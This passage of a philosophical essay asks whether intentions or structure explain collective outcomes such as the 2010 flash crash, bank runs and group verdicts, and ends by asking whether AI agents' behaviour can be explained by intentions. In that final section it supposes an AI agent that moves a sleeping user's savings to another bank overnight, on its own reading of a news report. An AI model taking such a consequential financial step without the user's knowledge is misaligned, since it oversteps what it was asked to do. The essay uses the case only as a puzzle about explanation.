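WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quoted an industry analyst, Paul Zubulake, who concluded from the regulators' findings that "there was no market manipulation". In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. He had used a program to place large sell orders slightly above the market price, where nobody was likely to accept them. The program moved the orders as the price moved and cancelled them before anyone could buy. Other traders saw the orders and expected heavy selling, and Sarao profited when the price moved in response. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to spoofing, which means placing orders that one intends to cancel.

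The authorities said that Sarao used the program for more than two hours on 6 May, with orders worth up to about $200 million, and that he contributed to the conditions behind the crash. How much he contributed is uncertain. He had switched the program off by about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and he used similar methods on many other days without a crash.

If he did contribute to the crash, his intentions to deceive other traders and to profit from a dip in the price would help explain it, but neither was an intention to crash the market. We can apply the test that separated leaders who risked war from leaders who wanted it by asking whether he would have been disappointed if the market had not crashed. His plan would have succeeded completely if the price had dipped slightly and recovered, whereas the agitator who pays a bystander to break a second window fails unless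 there is a riot.

Sarao wanted a dip in prices, not the collapse that followed, so his wish for prices to fall does not show that he intended the crash. His deception explains some of the pressure on prices that afternoon, but not why a dip could so easily become a collapse.

### Where the reasons run out

Programs made many of the sales on 6 May without an immediate human decision. Someone at Waddell & Reed chose the 9 per cent rule for a reason, but the program could sell faster at 2:44 without anyone wanting it to. That reason explains the choice of rule, and the rule explains the individual sales. The insurers of 1987 also followed computer models, but people often carried out the trades and fell behind, which gave other traders a weekend to prepare. In 2010 most of the fall was over before people could have met to discuss it.

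In all these cases we can say why a particular person sold, or why she adopted a rule that led her to sell. But her reasons do not explain how her selling gave others a reason to sell. In Diamond's bank, each payment of $1.28 leaves less for those who wait. In 1987 sales lowered prices, and lower prices led to further sales under the models. In 2010 sales again led to further sales by lowering prices and, because of the 9 per cent rule, also by raising the volume of trading. The people involved may know about such a link. The traders who sold ahead of the insurers did, and this gave them a reason to sell sooner.

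Deposit insurance and trading halts act on this link without changing people's aims. The five-second halt on 6 May gave buyers time to come back without making anyone less afraid of losses or less eager for profit. The price then rose while the largest seller was still selling.

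## Whether the intentions or the structure do the explaining

The trading halt of May 2010 might suggest that the structure of the market explains the crash and that the traders' reasons mattered little. Structure here means the conditions people face regardless of what they want, including the rules they act under and how one person's choice affects another's.

Émile Durkheim, a founder of French sociology, argued in 1895 that we should look for the cause of a social fact among earlier social facts, not in the minds of individuals (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*). His German contemporary Max Weber took the opposite view, methodological individualism. He held that we must explain social events by the actions of individuals, and those actions by the attitudes behind them.

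### Weber, Popper and Watkins

Weber accepted talk of states and companies as if they were persons who plan and suffer losses. But he thought sociologists should treat such bodies only as the results of individuals' acts, because we can understand only those acts from the agent's point of view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* illustrates what he meant by an action: coughing is only behaviour, but apologising for the cough is an action, since it has a motive that other people can grasp. For Weber, a sociologist who knows that a bank lost half its deposits in a week, but not why anyone withdrew money, does not yet understand the run.

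Friedrich Hayek took the same view of economics. Suppose that the price of wheat always moves with the date of the first frost. We can rely on this correlation, but we understand it only once we know that frost cuts the harvest and leaves buyers competing for less grain. Hayek did not assume that people's actions have the results they intend. In one of his examples, someone crossing a wood picks the easiest way through and tramples it slightly, which makes it easier for the next person. Eventually a path forms that nobody planned. Hayek still wanted to know what the walkers were trying to do, partly because it explains why they keep taking the easiest way.

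Karl Popper's student J. W. N. Watkins gave the doctrine its best-known form in the 1950s. He accepted that one large-scale fact can explain another, as full employment can explain inflation, but he called this a "half-way" explanation. A full or "rock-bottom" explanation deduces the large-scale fact from statements about the dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations of individuals. These individuals can be anonymous, so Watkins would have needed only an account of what typical depositors wanted and believed.

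Weber started with individuals because we can understand their actions. Popper gave up this reason. He thought that social scientists look for causes just as physicists do, and that understanding plays no special part in their work. This leaves it unclear why those causes should be individual ones. The sociologist Lars Udehn adds that being able to explain an event in terms of individuals does not mean that we should. A central banker who only needs to know whether to expect inflation may be content with Watkins's half-way explanation.

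### What counts as a fact about an individual

In 1968 the British political theorist Steven Lukes attacked the idea of an explanation that mentions only individuals. Lukes (1968), in *Methodological individualism reconsidered*, sorts the things we can say about a person by how much society they presuppose:

- Her genes and brain states presuppose no society at all.
- Aggression and gratification presuppose a mind, but still no society.
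- Cooperation, power and esteem presuppose a social setting, but no particular institution.
- Cashing a cheque, saluting and voting presuppose particular institutions.

Describing someone as withdrawing savings, like describing someone as cashing a cheque, presupposes banks. Lukes borrows an example from the philosopher Maurice Mandelbaum, in which a Martian sees a man mark a piece of paper that someone has handed him through iron bars. The Martian understands what he saw when told that a bank teller was certifying a withdrawal slip, which nobody could explain to him without the idea of a bank. Individualists who rule out such descriptions cannot say what the depositor did, and those who allow them have not eliminated social facts. Lukes says they have merely "swept under the carpet" the facts about banks that are built into the description of the teller.

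The objection works against anyone who wants to ban social vocabulary, but it is doubtful that many individualists wanted to. In their interview with Lukes for *The Palgrave Handbook of Methodological Individualism*, Bulle and Di Iorio complain that reading individualists this way imposes ideas from the philosophy of language on writers such as Menger and Weber, who did not share them. Watkins accepted that people run into social obstacles, but insisted that these obstacles, apart from physical things, consist of other people with their habits, inertia, loyalties and rivalries.

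Suppose Watkins is right that a bank's rule of paying people in order of arrival is nothing more than what its clerks and managers are disposed to do. We can still ask which facts about the people involved explain why the bank closed. The depositors' aims and the order in which the clerks pay them are both facts about people.

### The argument from other intentions

Those who favour structure can argue as follows:

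1. Something explains an outcome only if it made a difference, so that without it the outcome would not have come about.
2. Many collective outcomes would have come about under many other sets of intentions, provided the structure was the same.
3. In those cases, the actual intentions did not make the difference.
4. The same outcomes would not have come about under a different structure.
5. Therefore the structure explains them.

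Premise 2 is hard to check in a real crash, because nobody can rerun the crash with different people. In a laboratory market, researchers can keep the rules and replace the traders.

### Programs that bid at random

In 1993 the economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published an experiment in which some of the traders had no intentions. They used a computerised double auction, a market where buyers and sellers can name prices at any time and a trade takes place when a bid meets an offer. Each buyer had a value for each unit, and each seller had a cost. In some sessions the traders were business students trying to make a profit. In others they were programs that picked prices at random between 1 and 200, with no memory or ability to learn.

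Gode and Sunder wrote two versions of the program. The first could pick any price from 1 to 200. The second could not trade at a loss, so a buyer with a value of 120 picked a price between 1 and 120, and a seller with a cost of 70 picked a price between 70 and 200.

They measured efficiency, the traders' total gains as a share of the largest total they could have made. Suppose a unit is worth 10 to one buyer and 6 to another, and costs one seller 2 and another 8. The largest possible gain is 8, when the buyer at 10 buys from the seller at 2 and the others do not trade. If the buyer at 6 buys from that seller first, and the buyer at 10 has to buy from the seller at 8, the total gain is 4 + 2 = 6, an efficiency of 75 per cent.

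Across five markets with different values and costs, the students averaged an efficiency of 97.6 per cent. The random programs that could not trade at a loss averaged 98.7 per cent, and the unrestricted ones 78.3 per cent. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of such a market comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. The structure has this effect because every trade adds to the total gain if nobody can trade at a loss, and buyers with high values tend to trade first, since they can bid higher.

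In 1997 the computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that the result does not extend to prices. The random programs' prices average close to the equilibrium price only in special cases, such as when the supply and demand curves are roughly mirror images. Suppose that every buyer values a unit at 150, every seller's cost is 50, and there are more sellers than buyers. Sellers who want to make a sale will undercut one another until the price is close to 50. Random programs will trade at prices scattered between 50 and 150, so their average will be higher. The market can still be perfectly efficient, because every trade creates a gain of 100 whatever the price. Cliff and Bruten then wrote programs that adjusted their profit margins in response to the bids and trades around them, and these programs traded close to the equilibrium price.

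*Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* reports a replication in which even the efficiency result depended on a subtle assumption about the market's rules that nobody had noticed. This hardly undermines the view that the rules explain the result, but it does mean that not all rules would produce it.

A more serious doubt concerns the ban on losses, which Gode and Sunder regarded as a discipline that the market imposes. In most real markets, a buyer can pay more than a thing is worth to her, and she avoids doing so because she does not want to lose money. The ban therefore seems to stand in for a very simple aim, and it accounts for the whole difference between 78.3 and 98.7 per cent. On this reading, an efficient market does require traders to have an aim, though only this modest one.

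### A crash rather than what?

The American philosopher Alan Garfinkel argued in *Forms of Explanation* (1981) that a "why" question is incomplete until we know which alternatives it contrasts. According to *50 words for snow 6 explanations and phenomena*, Bas van Fraassen independently developed a similar account at about the same time. Garfinkel's example is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked by a priest why he robbed banks and supposedly answered that he did it because that was where the money was. The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of other places.

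Garfinkel also imagines a teacher who decides before an exam to give exactly one A. Mary writes the best paper and gets the A. Her work explains why she got it and her classmates did not, but no student's work explains why there was only one A, since there would have been only one even if everyone had written brilliantly.

We can separate several questions about a bank's collapse in the same way. One is why this depositor lost her savings when her neighbour did not, and the answer may be that she stopped for lunch. Another is why the run began on Tuesday and not a month later, and the answer may be a newspaper story that morning. A third is why this bank was vulnerable to a run when the insured bank across the street was not, and the answer is that this bank's deposits were uninsured.

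The structure of Diamond's bank is the same whether or not the patient depositors expect a run, so it explains why both a run and no run were possible, but not which one happens. The bank is therefore a counterexample to the generalisation that structure explains why there was a crash at all, while individuals explain its timing and its victims.

Garfinkel's view also poses a problem for Watkins. Garfinkel denied that we could combine all the explanations of an event into one complete explanation, because we could contrast the event with endless alternatives. If he is right, a rock-bottom explanation of the run would be rock-bottom only for some questions about it.

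### Program explanation

*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Jackson and Pettit, 1992) proposes "program explanation" as an alternative to the common assumption that a more detailed explanation is always better, other things being equal. Jackson and Pettit find this assumption in Jon Elster, who wrote that "a more detailed explanation is also an end in itself". *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation* (Ylikoski, 2001) sets out program explanation using Jackson and Pettit's example of a closed flask of water that cracks when heated.

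Some particular molecules broke the glass, and a complete account of their movements would explain how. But if those molecules had missed, others would almost certainly have hit. The temperature of the water made it nearly certain that some molecules or other would break the flask. A high-level property such as temperature "programs for" a result if

- having the property involves, though not as cause and effect, having some low-level properties or other,
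- most of those low-level properties would generally produce a result of that kind in the circumstances, and
- the ones actually present did produce it.

Jackson and Pettit think that only the low-level properties have any causal effect, but that the high-level property is still relevant, because we can learn from it that the flask would have cracked even if the molecules had moved differently. We could not learn this from a list of the actual collisions.

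A rise in unemployment fits the model well, because it consists of particular people losing their jobs and might make it nearly certain that someone will fall behind on the rent. A bank's structure fits less well. The temperature of the water just is the motion of its molecules, but the fact that the bank has lent out its deposits is not made up of the depositors' intentions. It affects those intentions causally, when the depositors learn of it and worry.

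Ylikoski objects more generally that talk of "programming" is a metaphor, and that the model does not explain why the information it picks out should be explanatory. *A modest proposal for interpreting structural explanations* (1998) similarly denies that Jackson and Pettit treat the underlying problem in any importantly new way. Ylikoski's own view is that the two explanations answer different questions. If someone smells a cigar, the fact that somebody lit one in the room explains why she smelled a cigar rather than nothing. The routes the molecules took to her nose explain why she smelled it in exactly that way rather than a slightly different one. Ylikoski's account seems preferable because it keeps what was right about the flask example and connects it to Garfinkel's contrasts.

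It also exposes a weakness in the argument from other intentions. Premise 2 is true because "the bank closed" describes the outcome so roughly that many different sets of intentions would have fitted it. But so would many different structures. The bank would also have closed if it had lent out slightly less, or had two counters open instead of three. By steps 1 to 3, then, its actual structure did not make the difference either. To avoid this, someone who favours structure has to describe it roughly, for example as "the bank had promised more cash than it could raise". The individualist can then describe the intentions just as roughly, as "most depositors wanted to keep their money and expected a run". The argument therefore supports rough descriptions over detailed ones, for both structures and intentions.

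### Coleman's diagram

Individualists can also reply that structure has effects only through people who respond to it. *Impersonal social causes?* places the eruption of Vesuvius, which destroyed Pompeii without any human action, outside social science. Midtown Manhattan has no petroleum refineries, perhaps because planners kept them out, or because land there costs too much for a refinery to be profitable. On the second account, nobody aimed to keep refineries out of Manhattan, but the price of land still had its effect through firms that considered it and built elsewhere.

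The American sociologist James Coleman made a diagram of this idea the centre of his *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990). It has an upper level for society and a lower one for individuals. Here it is for a bank run:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Macro level** | The bank has lent out most of its deposits, and a newspaper reports that it is in trouble | The bank closes |
| **Micro level** | Each depositor expects the others to withdraw | Each depositor withdraws |

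For Coleman, an arrow straight across the top, from the newspaper report to the closure, is at best shorthand for a longer route. The report changes what depositors expect (down), their expectations lead them to withdraw (across), and the withdrawals together empty the bank (up). Coleman's own illustration was Weber's theory that Protestant doctrine gave believers certain values, that these values changed how they worked and saved, and that this conduct helped to produce capitalism. He thought Weber had neglected the last step, from individual conduct to an economic system.

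The diagram supports the individualist's claim that every route passes through people. It gives less support to the claim that people's intentions explain most of the outcome, since intentions appear mainly in the step across the bottom, while the step up is an aggregation mechanism. Gode and Sunder's programs suggest that a random number generator might even replace the step across the bottom.

Suppose each of the 75 patient depositors in Diamond's bank-run example tosses a coin to decide whether to withdraw. On average about 37 of them do, which with the 25 impatient depositors makes about 62 withdrawals. The bank can pay 78, and the chance of more withdrawals than that is roughly one in ten thousand. The bank's structure has not changed, but there is almost never a run, because a run needs depositors who respond to what they expect of one another. *Social structural explanation* distinguishes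 structural explanations that are independent of psychology from those that are not. The efficiency of the double auction comes close to having an explanation of the first kind, but a bank run does not.

### When one person matters

If all hundred depositors run, any 21 of the patient ones could have stayed at home and the bank would still have run out of cash. No single depositor's decision made a difference to the closure. Their decisions did make a difference together, because if 22 of them had stayed at home, the bank could have paid everyone in the queue. The closure depends on a widely shared expectation, but we can explain the closure without knowing which people shared that expectation. The structure also did not force anyone to join the run. *Atomism versus holism in social ontology* (2023) rightly treats the freedom of individuals as a separate question from whether the individual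 or the social level has priority in explanation.

At other times one person's choice matters a great deal, as in the crowd of one hundred, where replacing a single person ended the riot. The opening of the Berlin Wall is a historical example. On the evening of 9 November 1989 Günter Schabowski, a spokesman for East Germany's ruling party, announced at a press conference that citizens would be free to travel to the West. When a journalist asked when this would take effect, he looked through his papers and said that, as far as he knew, it was immediately. The government had meant the rules to start the next day and to require people to apply for permission first. Thousands of East Berliners heard the news and went to the border crossings. Before midnight, guards who had no clear orders began to let them through.

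Neither Schabowski nor the government intended to open the border that night. If Schabowski had read his papers more carefully, the border would probably have stayed closed until at least the next day. A structural explanation that left out him and his press conference could not account for the timing, even if it covered everything about East Germany's economy and politics.

Yet his mistake had this effect only because many people already wanted to cross and were following the news. The same mistake about fishing licences would have brought nobody into the streets. His mistake also matters less if we ask why the border opened that autumn rather than ten years later, since the government had already decided to relax the travel rules before the press conference.

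## Whether a group can have an intention that its members lack

People say that the East German government decided in 1989 to relax its travel rules, that the market panicked in October 1987, and that Germany wanted war in 1914. Each of these statements applies to a group a verb that normally describes a person's state of mind. If such statements are ever literally true, we can't show that an outcome was unintended just by checking what each member intended, because the group itself might have intended it.

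Some sentences about groups don't raise this problem. *Towards a Mechanistically Neutral Account of Acting Jointly* (Butterfill and Sinigaglia, 2022) compares "The tiny leaves fell from the tree" with "The tiny leaves blocked the drain". Each leaf fell, but no single leaf blocked the drain. "The depositors emptied the bank" is like the second sentence, since it is true of the depositors together but of none of them alone. Like the leaves, the depositors had a collective effect, but that doesn't mean they had a collective aim.

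A group could have an aim in two ways. Its members might hold a joint intention, as two people do when they carry a table together, which requires each of them to care at least a little whether it arrives. Or the group might be a group agent, organised so that it has aims and beliefs of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates the difference with an example. The United States funds physics to win the space race, and a graduate student does rocket research with the money. She belongs to the country that is trying to win, but she doesn't care about the race and only wants a career and a way to pay her mortgage.

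### Joint intention

John Searle, who devised the case of the business-school graduates, also imagined people scattered around a park who run to a shelter when it starts to rain. A group of dancers performing in the park could make exactly the same movements. Searle argues that the difference lies in what each person intends. A picnicker runs because she wants to stay dry, whereas a dancer runs as her part of what "we" are doing. He thinks this "we-intention" is a basic kind of attitude that can't be reduced to ordinary intentions plus beliefs about other people, although it exists entirely in one person's head. He therefore accepts that someone could have a we-intention while pushing a car with a companion she is hallucinating. Sellers in a crash resemble the picnickers. Together they cause the fall in prices that they are trying to escape, but none of them thinks of her sale as her part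 in something that "we" are doing.

Michael Bratman, an American philosopher, builds joint intentions out of ordinary ones. On his account, two people share an intention to paint a house if

- each intends that they paint it,
- each intends that they do so because of both their intentions, and by way of plans that fit together, and
- all of this is common knowledge between them.

Two people do not share an intention to paint a house if one plans to paint it all green, the other plans to paint it all purple, and neither is willing to adjust. David Velleman and others object to Bratman's first condition, that each person intends that they paint the house, because a person can intend only what is up to her to settle, and she can't settle what somebody else will do. Bratman replies that she can intend that they paint the house if she can reliably predict that the other person will intend it too.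 Sellers in a crash fail the first condition because none of them intends that they all sell. Their plans also conflict, since each wants to sell before the others do and they cannot all succeed.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert holds that people who act together owe each other something. If Jack and Sue are out for a walk together and Jack strides so far ahead that Sue can't keep up, she is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert explains this by a joint commitment, which people create by each showing that they are ready for it, and which none of them can cancel alone. Bratman thinks such obligations usually accompany joint action but are not essential to it. In his example, two people are pillaging together even though neither has a right to complain that the other is plundering too slowly. Gilbert replies that they do have obligations to each other, though not moral ones. On either view, people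 selling shares have no such obligations to each other. An investor who changes her mind and starts buying has broken no commitment to the people still selling.

These accounts may demand too much. Seemann (2009), in *Why We Did It*, describes a protest march in which one marcher wants to end the war and another, new to the area, mainly wants to make friends. If asked what they are doing, both can answer "We are protesting against the war", but they will answer Anscombe's question "Why?" differently. Seemann concludes that people can act together without all sharing an overarching intention. Even this weaker standard excludes the sellers, because an investor asked what she is doing will answer "I am selling my shares", not "We are selling our shares".

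### Between a crowd and a team

Suppose news of a company's bad practices gets around and people stop buying its products, although nobody has called for a boycott. One customer says she just doesn't buy unethical products, but she would have kept buying these if her friends had, and she would have been disappointed to find she was the only one who stopped. Martens and Roelofs (2019), in *Implicit Coordination*, conclude that her intention is partly about what "we" buy, even though she is not aware of this. They call such behaviour "quasi-joint", meaning that people's goals overlap without being fully shared, and each person is more likely to act because she is aware that others are acting.

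Martens and Roelofs classify collective behaviour by how far people want the overall result and how far each acts because others do. The extreme cases look like this:

| | Each acts independently | Each acts because others do |
|---|---|---|
| **They want the overall result** | Scattered campaigners for one cause who have never heard of each other | Joint action |
| **They don't care about it** | Walkers who wear a path across a lawn | A fashion |
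| **They dislike it** | Walkers who are sorry about the path | The herders' overgrazed pasture |

Quasi-joint action lies towards the top of the table, between the two columns. Most bank runs and crashes belong at the bottom right. But if angry depositors each withdraw their savings to help empty the vault, and the sight of the queue encourages others to do the same, the run is at least quasi-joint, even though it might look like any other run to an onlooker.

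One risk here is inventing hidden aims to explain whatever people happen to do together. Martens and Roelofs admit that people's underlying intentions are often hard to identify. It helps to ask, as with the customer, whether a person would have been disappointed if nobody had joined her. Most people who sell in a crash would be delighted if nobody else sold, which suggests that they don't intend to sell together.

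Butterfill and Sinigaglia go further and allow actions to have a collective goal without anybody intending it. On their account, actions have a collective goal if something coordinates them in a way that would normally help to bring the goal about. For example, scent marks may coordinate ants that farm fungus as they feed it and protect it from disease. Taken literally, this account seems to include bank runs, since a newspaper story can coordinate withdrawals in a way that normally helps to close the bank. But the two cases probably differ when something gets in the way of the outcome. The ants act to protect the fungus if disease threatens it, whereas depositors stop withdrawing if the government guarantees their deposits, and don't look for another way to close the bank.

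### Three judges

The best-known argument for group agents starts from a problem that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013), people first noticed in jurisprudence. Suppose three judges must decide whether a man owes damages for breaking a contract. By law, he owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break its terms? | Must he pay? |
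|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge's opinions are consistent, but the majority's are not. If the court followed the majority on every question, it would hold that there was a valid contract, that the man broke it, and that he does not have to pay.

The court could instead vote only on the last question. The man would then not have to pay, but the court could not give reasons that a majority of its judges accept. Or it could vote on the first two questions and derive the verdict from the answers. He would then have to pay, although two of the three judges think he shouldn't. With one more condition, a group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three colleagues who will take the train only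 if it is safe, quick and scenic enough. Each thinks it fails just one condition, a different one in each case. All three are therefore against taking the train, yet for each condition, a majority thinks the train meets it.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit developed this into a theory of group agency in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Pettit had argued earlier that anything with intentions must be minimally rational. Its views must be consistent, and it must form the further views and take the actions that they require. In 2002, List and Pettit proved that a group cannot guarantee such rationality by voting on each question separately. Suppose a procedure gives every member equal weight and settles every question by the same rule, using only the members' answers to that question. If the questions are connected, some combinations of consistent individual views will produce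 incomplete or inconsistent answers for the group.

A court or company that wants to stay consistent must therefore sometimes answer a question on the basis of its answers to other questions, including ones it settled years ago. It might derive its conclusions from its premises, or take a trial vote and reconsider if the results conflict. Either way, its view on a question may differ from that of most of its members. List and Pettit infer that a group organised like this has beliefs and aims of its own, though they do not think it contains anything besides its members and the way they are organised.

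Suppose that the court derives its verdict from the first two answers, so the man has to pay. The natural explanation is that the court found that there was a valid contract and that he broke it, although only Judge A believes both. Now suppose that new evidence persuades Judge B that the contract was not valid. A majority now denies that there was a valid contract, so the court rules that he doesn't have to pay. Yet no judge has changed their mind about whether he should pay, so their opinions on that question alone cannot explain the new verdict.

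### The reply that members and rules are enough

A sceptic can accept all this and still deny that the court has a mind of its own. Suppose each judge wants the court to be consistent, and so intends to follow the rule that the verdict must fit the majority's answers to the first two questions. The judges' votes and their intention to follow the rule then explain the verdict completely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to Pettit.

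The philosopher Kirk Ludwig defends the general view behind the objection. On his analysis, "they painted the house" means that there was one event of which each of them was an agent, not that a further thing, the group, painted it. He extends this approach to institutions, whose members act in roles that depend on what people accept. This is more plausible than the older view, associated with the philosopher Anthony Quinton, that a group's attitudes are shorthand for those of its members. "The court thinks he must pay" cannot be shorthand for "most of the judges think he must pay", because most of them think he need not.

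Ludwig seems to be right about what a court consists of, but it doesn't follow that the court has no view. Two of the judges intended to vote honestly and follow the rule, and neither wanted the man to pay. We can describe the verdict in terms of their votes and the rule, or say that the court decided he must pay. The first description may simply state what makes the second true.

The reply also depends on somebody trying to keep the group consistent, and in a large company there may be no such person. A clerk may follow a rule to send back any contract that conflicts with an earlier one without knowing why the rule exists. The rule then produces much of the consistency that the reply attributed to the members' intentions.

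### A test of behaviour

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) set aside what a group is made of and count it as an agent if treating it as a single rational agent correctly predicts what it does. Deborah Tollefsen had already applied Daniel Dennett's intentional stance to groups. Taking that stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and aims. The new test is more demanding because the prediction must also be right when someone intervenes, for example by changing what the members want.

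The test compares two models. The detailed model includes every member, what each of them wants, and how each responds to the others. The simple model replaces them with one agent that has one goal. A translation between the models specifies, for each change to the members, what corresponding change to make to the single agent. We can then predict the effect of an intervention in two ways:

1. Change the members in the detailed model, let them all respond to one another, and summarise what the group does.
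2. Translate the change, apply it to the single agent, and see what that agent does.

The simple model is a valid abstraction of the detailed one if the two predictions agree for every intervention that the translation covers. A model that matches the group only when nobody intervenes does not meet this condition.

Jørgensen and colleagues developed the test with networks of AI systems in mind, but they tried it on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point, and lose as the world total rises. The interventions make individual citizens less keen on pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate these changes in citizens into changes in what each country "wants". They then tried to predict pollution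 after 500 new interventions. Their baseline predicted the same pollution as without any intervention.

| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error when treating countries as agents | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

(The errors are average absolute errors, added up over the five countries.)

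Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens. This total has the same mathematical form as one citizen's benefit, so the country behaves exactly like a single agent, and the small error comes from estimating what that agent wants. Under the median rule, the country adopts the middle vote, and treating it as an agent still works well. Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn by lot decides for the country, and treating it as an agent does worse than the baseline. In any one draw, each country does exactly what one rational person wants, but it has no goal that lasts from one draw to the next.

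Passing the test does not show that a group has an aim its members lack. Suppose three citizens prefer pollution levels of 1, 2 and 6, and each one's loss is the square of the distance from her favourite. The median rule gives 2, which is one citizen's favourite, while the level with the smallest total loss is 3, which is nobody's favourite.

The test also has trouble with people who share a goal. Suppose two friends want to meet. Each gets a payoff of 2 if they meet in the park, 1 if they meet at the station, and nothing if they miss each other. A single agent in control of both would send them to the park. But if each expects the other at the station, neither gains by going to the park alone, so they may end up at the station, and the pair does not count as one agent. If each assumed that the other would adapt to her choice, both would go to the park and the pair would pass the test. Whether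 the pair passes therefore depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

The framework describes equilibria but not how people reach them, and much of a crash happens before they reach one. Jørgensen and colleagues do not claim that agency consists only of rational, goal-directed behaviour. Their test does not establish whether a group can make a promise or deserve blame.

### A panic, a cartel and an army

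A panic fails the test for any goal we could plausibly give it. Suppose all the deposits in Diamond's bank belonged to one woman who needed a quarter of the money after a year and wanted to keep the rest safe. She would leave the rest where it was, because waiting would earn her more. If the crowd's goal were to close the bank, deposit insurance would not stop the run. "The market panicked" is therefore a figure of speech for many people frightening one another. It can summarise what they did, but it doesn't give the market's reason, because the market had none.

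A cartel, a group of firms that agree to keep prices high, is a harder case. Suppose two firms can make a product at no cost, and its price is 12 minus the total number of units they sell. A single owner would sell 6 units at a price of 6. Two competing firms would sell 4 each at a price of 4. A tax of 3 per unit raises the single owner's price by 1.5, to 7.5, and the competitors' price by 2, to 6. So the size of the price increase can show whether the firms are acting as one. A cartel responds like the single owner only while its members keep to their agreement. Without the tax, each member earns 18 by selling its 3 units, but could earn 20.25 by secretly selling 4.5.

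This example also shows why we have to restrict the goals that we allow. With a tax of *t*, the competing firms' total sales *Q* are exactly what a single agent would choose in order to maximise

(12 − *t*)*Q* − ¾*Q*².

Neither firm is trying to maximise this quantity. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that anything can count as an agent if we may give it any goal we like. It would be strange to conclude that two competitors together form an agent with a goal that neither of them has. So successful prediction is probably not enough to show that a group has its own intentions. The court has a better claim to having its own intentions, because its members follow a procedure for settling what the court thinks and act on the result.

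An army usually passes the test and also has such a procedure. If the enemy destroys a bridge, the army looks for another crossing, and if a general dies, another officer takes over the attack. We can predict both responses from the aim of taking a town, even if most of the soldiers only want to get home. But the commanders have that aim, so not every member lacks it.

"Germany wanted war" could be a claim about individuals, that most Germans wanted war, or a claim about the government. Whether the government wanted war may depend on the day. On 30 July 1914, Chancellor Bethmann was urging Vienna to accept mediation while Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, was urging the Austrians to mobilise against Russia. Austria's foreign minister, Leopold Berchtold, reportedly asked which of them was in charge in Berlin. There may have been no fact about what the German government as a whole wanted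 that day. A few days later, its generals and railway officials were all carrying out one plan, and "Germany intended to attack France through Belgium" explains why so many troop trains were heading for the Belgian border.

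## Whether an AI system's behaviour can be explained by intentions

The program that sold Waddell & Reed's futures on 6 May 2010 followed a rule that somebody had chosen, but many newer systems don't follow rules that anyone wrote down. An AI agent, for example, pursues a task through a series of actions with little step-by-step direction. Suppose a depositor tells one to keep her savings safe, and one night it retrieves a worrying news report about her bank and moves her money elsewhere. She wanted her savings to be safe, but she was asleep and didn't know about the report.

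The user's intention explains why she gave the agent the instruction. The company that developed the agent wanted a product people would pay for, which explains why the agent exists and generally follows instructions. Neither intention explains why the agent transferred the money that night. If the agent had an aim and a belief of its own, they would explain the transfer just as a human depositor's aim and belief explain a trip to the bank. If it had neither, the transfer needs a different kind of explanation.

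Most such agents are built around a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word in a large collection of text. They then adjust them further so that the model is more likely to produce answers that people rate highly and solutions that pass tests. To write a reply, the model calculates which words are likely to come next, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software that carries out commands. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) did this with toy blocks in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. The model writes a command to measure a block, the software returns an estimate of its height, and the model writes its next command. An agent with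 access to a bank account works in much the same way. Its developers never wrote a rule about when to move a customer's savings, and they can't find one simply by inspecting the weights.

### Dennett's chess program

Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or from its code. It is far easier to assume that the computer is trying to win and registers the threats on the board, and then to work out its best move. This approach is the intentional stance, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett devised and Tollefsen applied to groups. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon et al., 2026) describes a player who predicts a move by supposing that the program "wants" to protect its queen, and stresses that the player need not assume anything about what the program really is.

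Philosophers disagree about whether a real belief or intention requires more than successful prediction. In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two views. On one, whether a person has a certain belief is an objective fact about her insides, like whether she has a certain virus. On the other, it is more like whether she has style. Dennett tries to keep something of both by arguing that beliefs are objective, but that we can detect them only by taking the intentional stance and seeing whether our predictions come true.

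The philosopher Ned Block objected by imagining a machine that stores a sensible reply for every conversation it could have in an hour. We could predict its replies by treating it as an intelligent speaker, yet it would only be looking up sentences. Good predictions are therefore not enough by themselves to show that intentions explain a system's behaviour. But nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store more conversations than there are atoms in the universe. If a system that can be built behaves sensibly in many new situations, that is at least some evidence that something inside it keeps track of the situation.

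### Watering the plants

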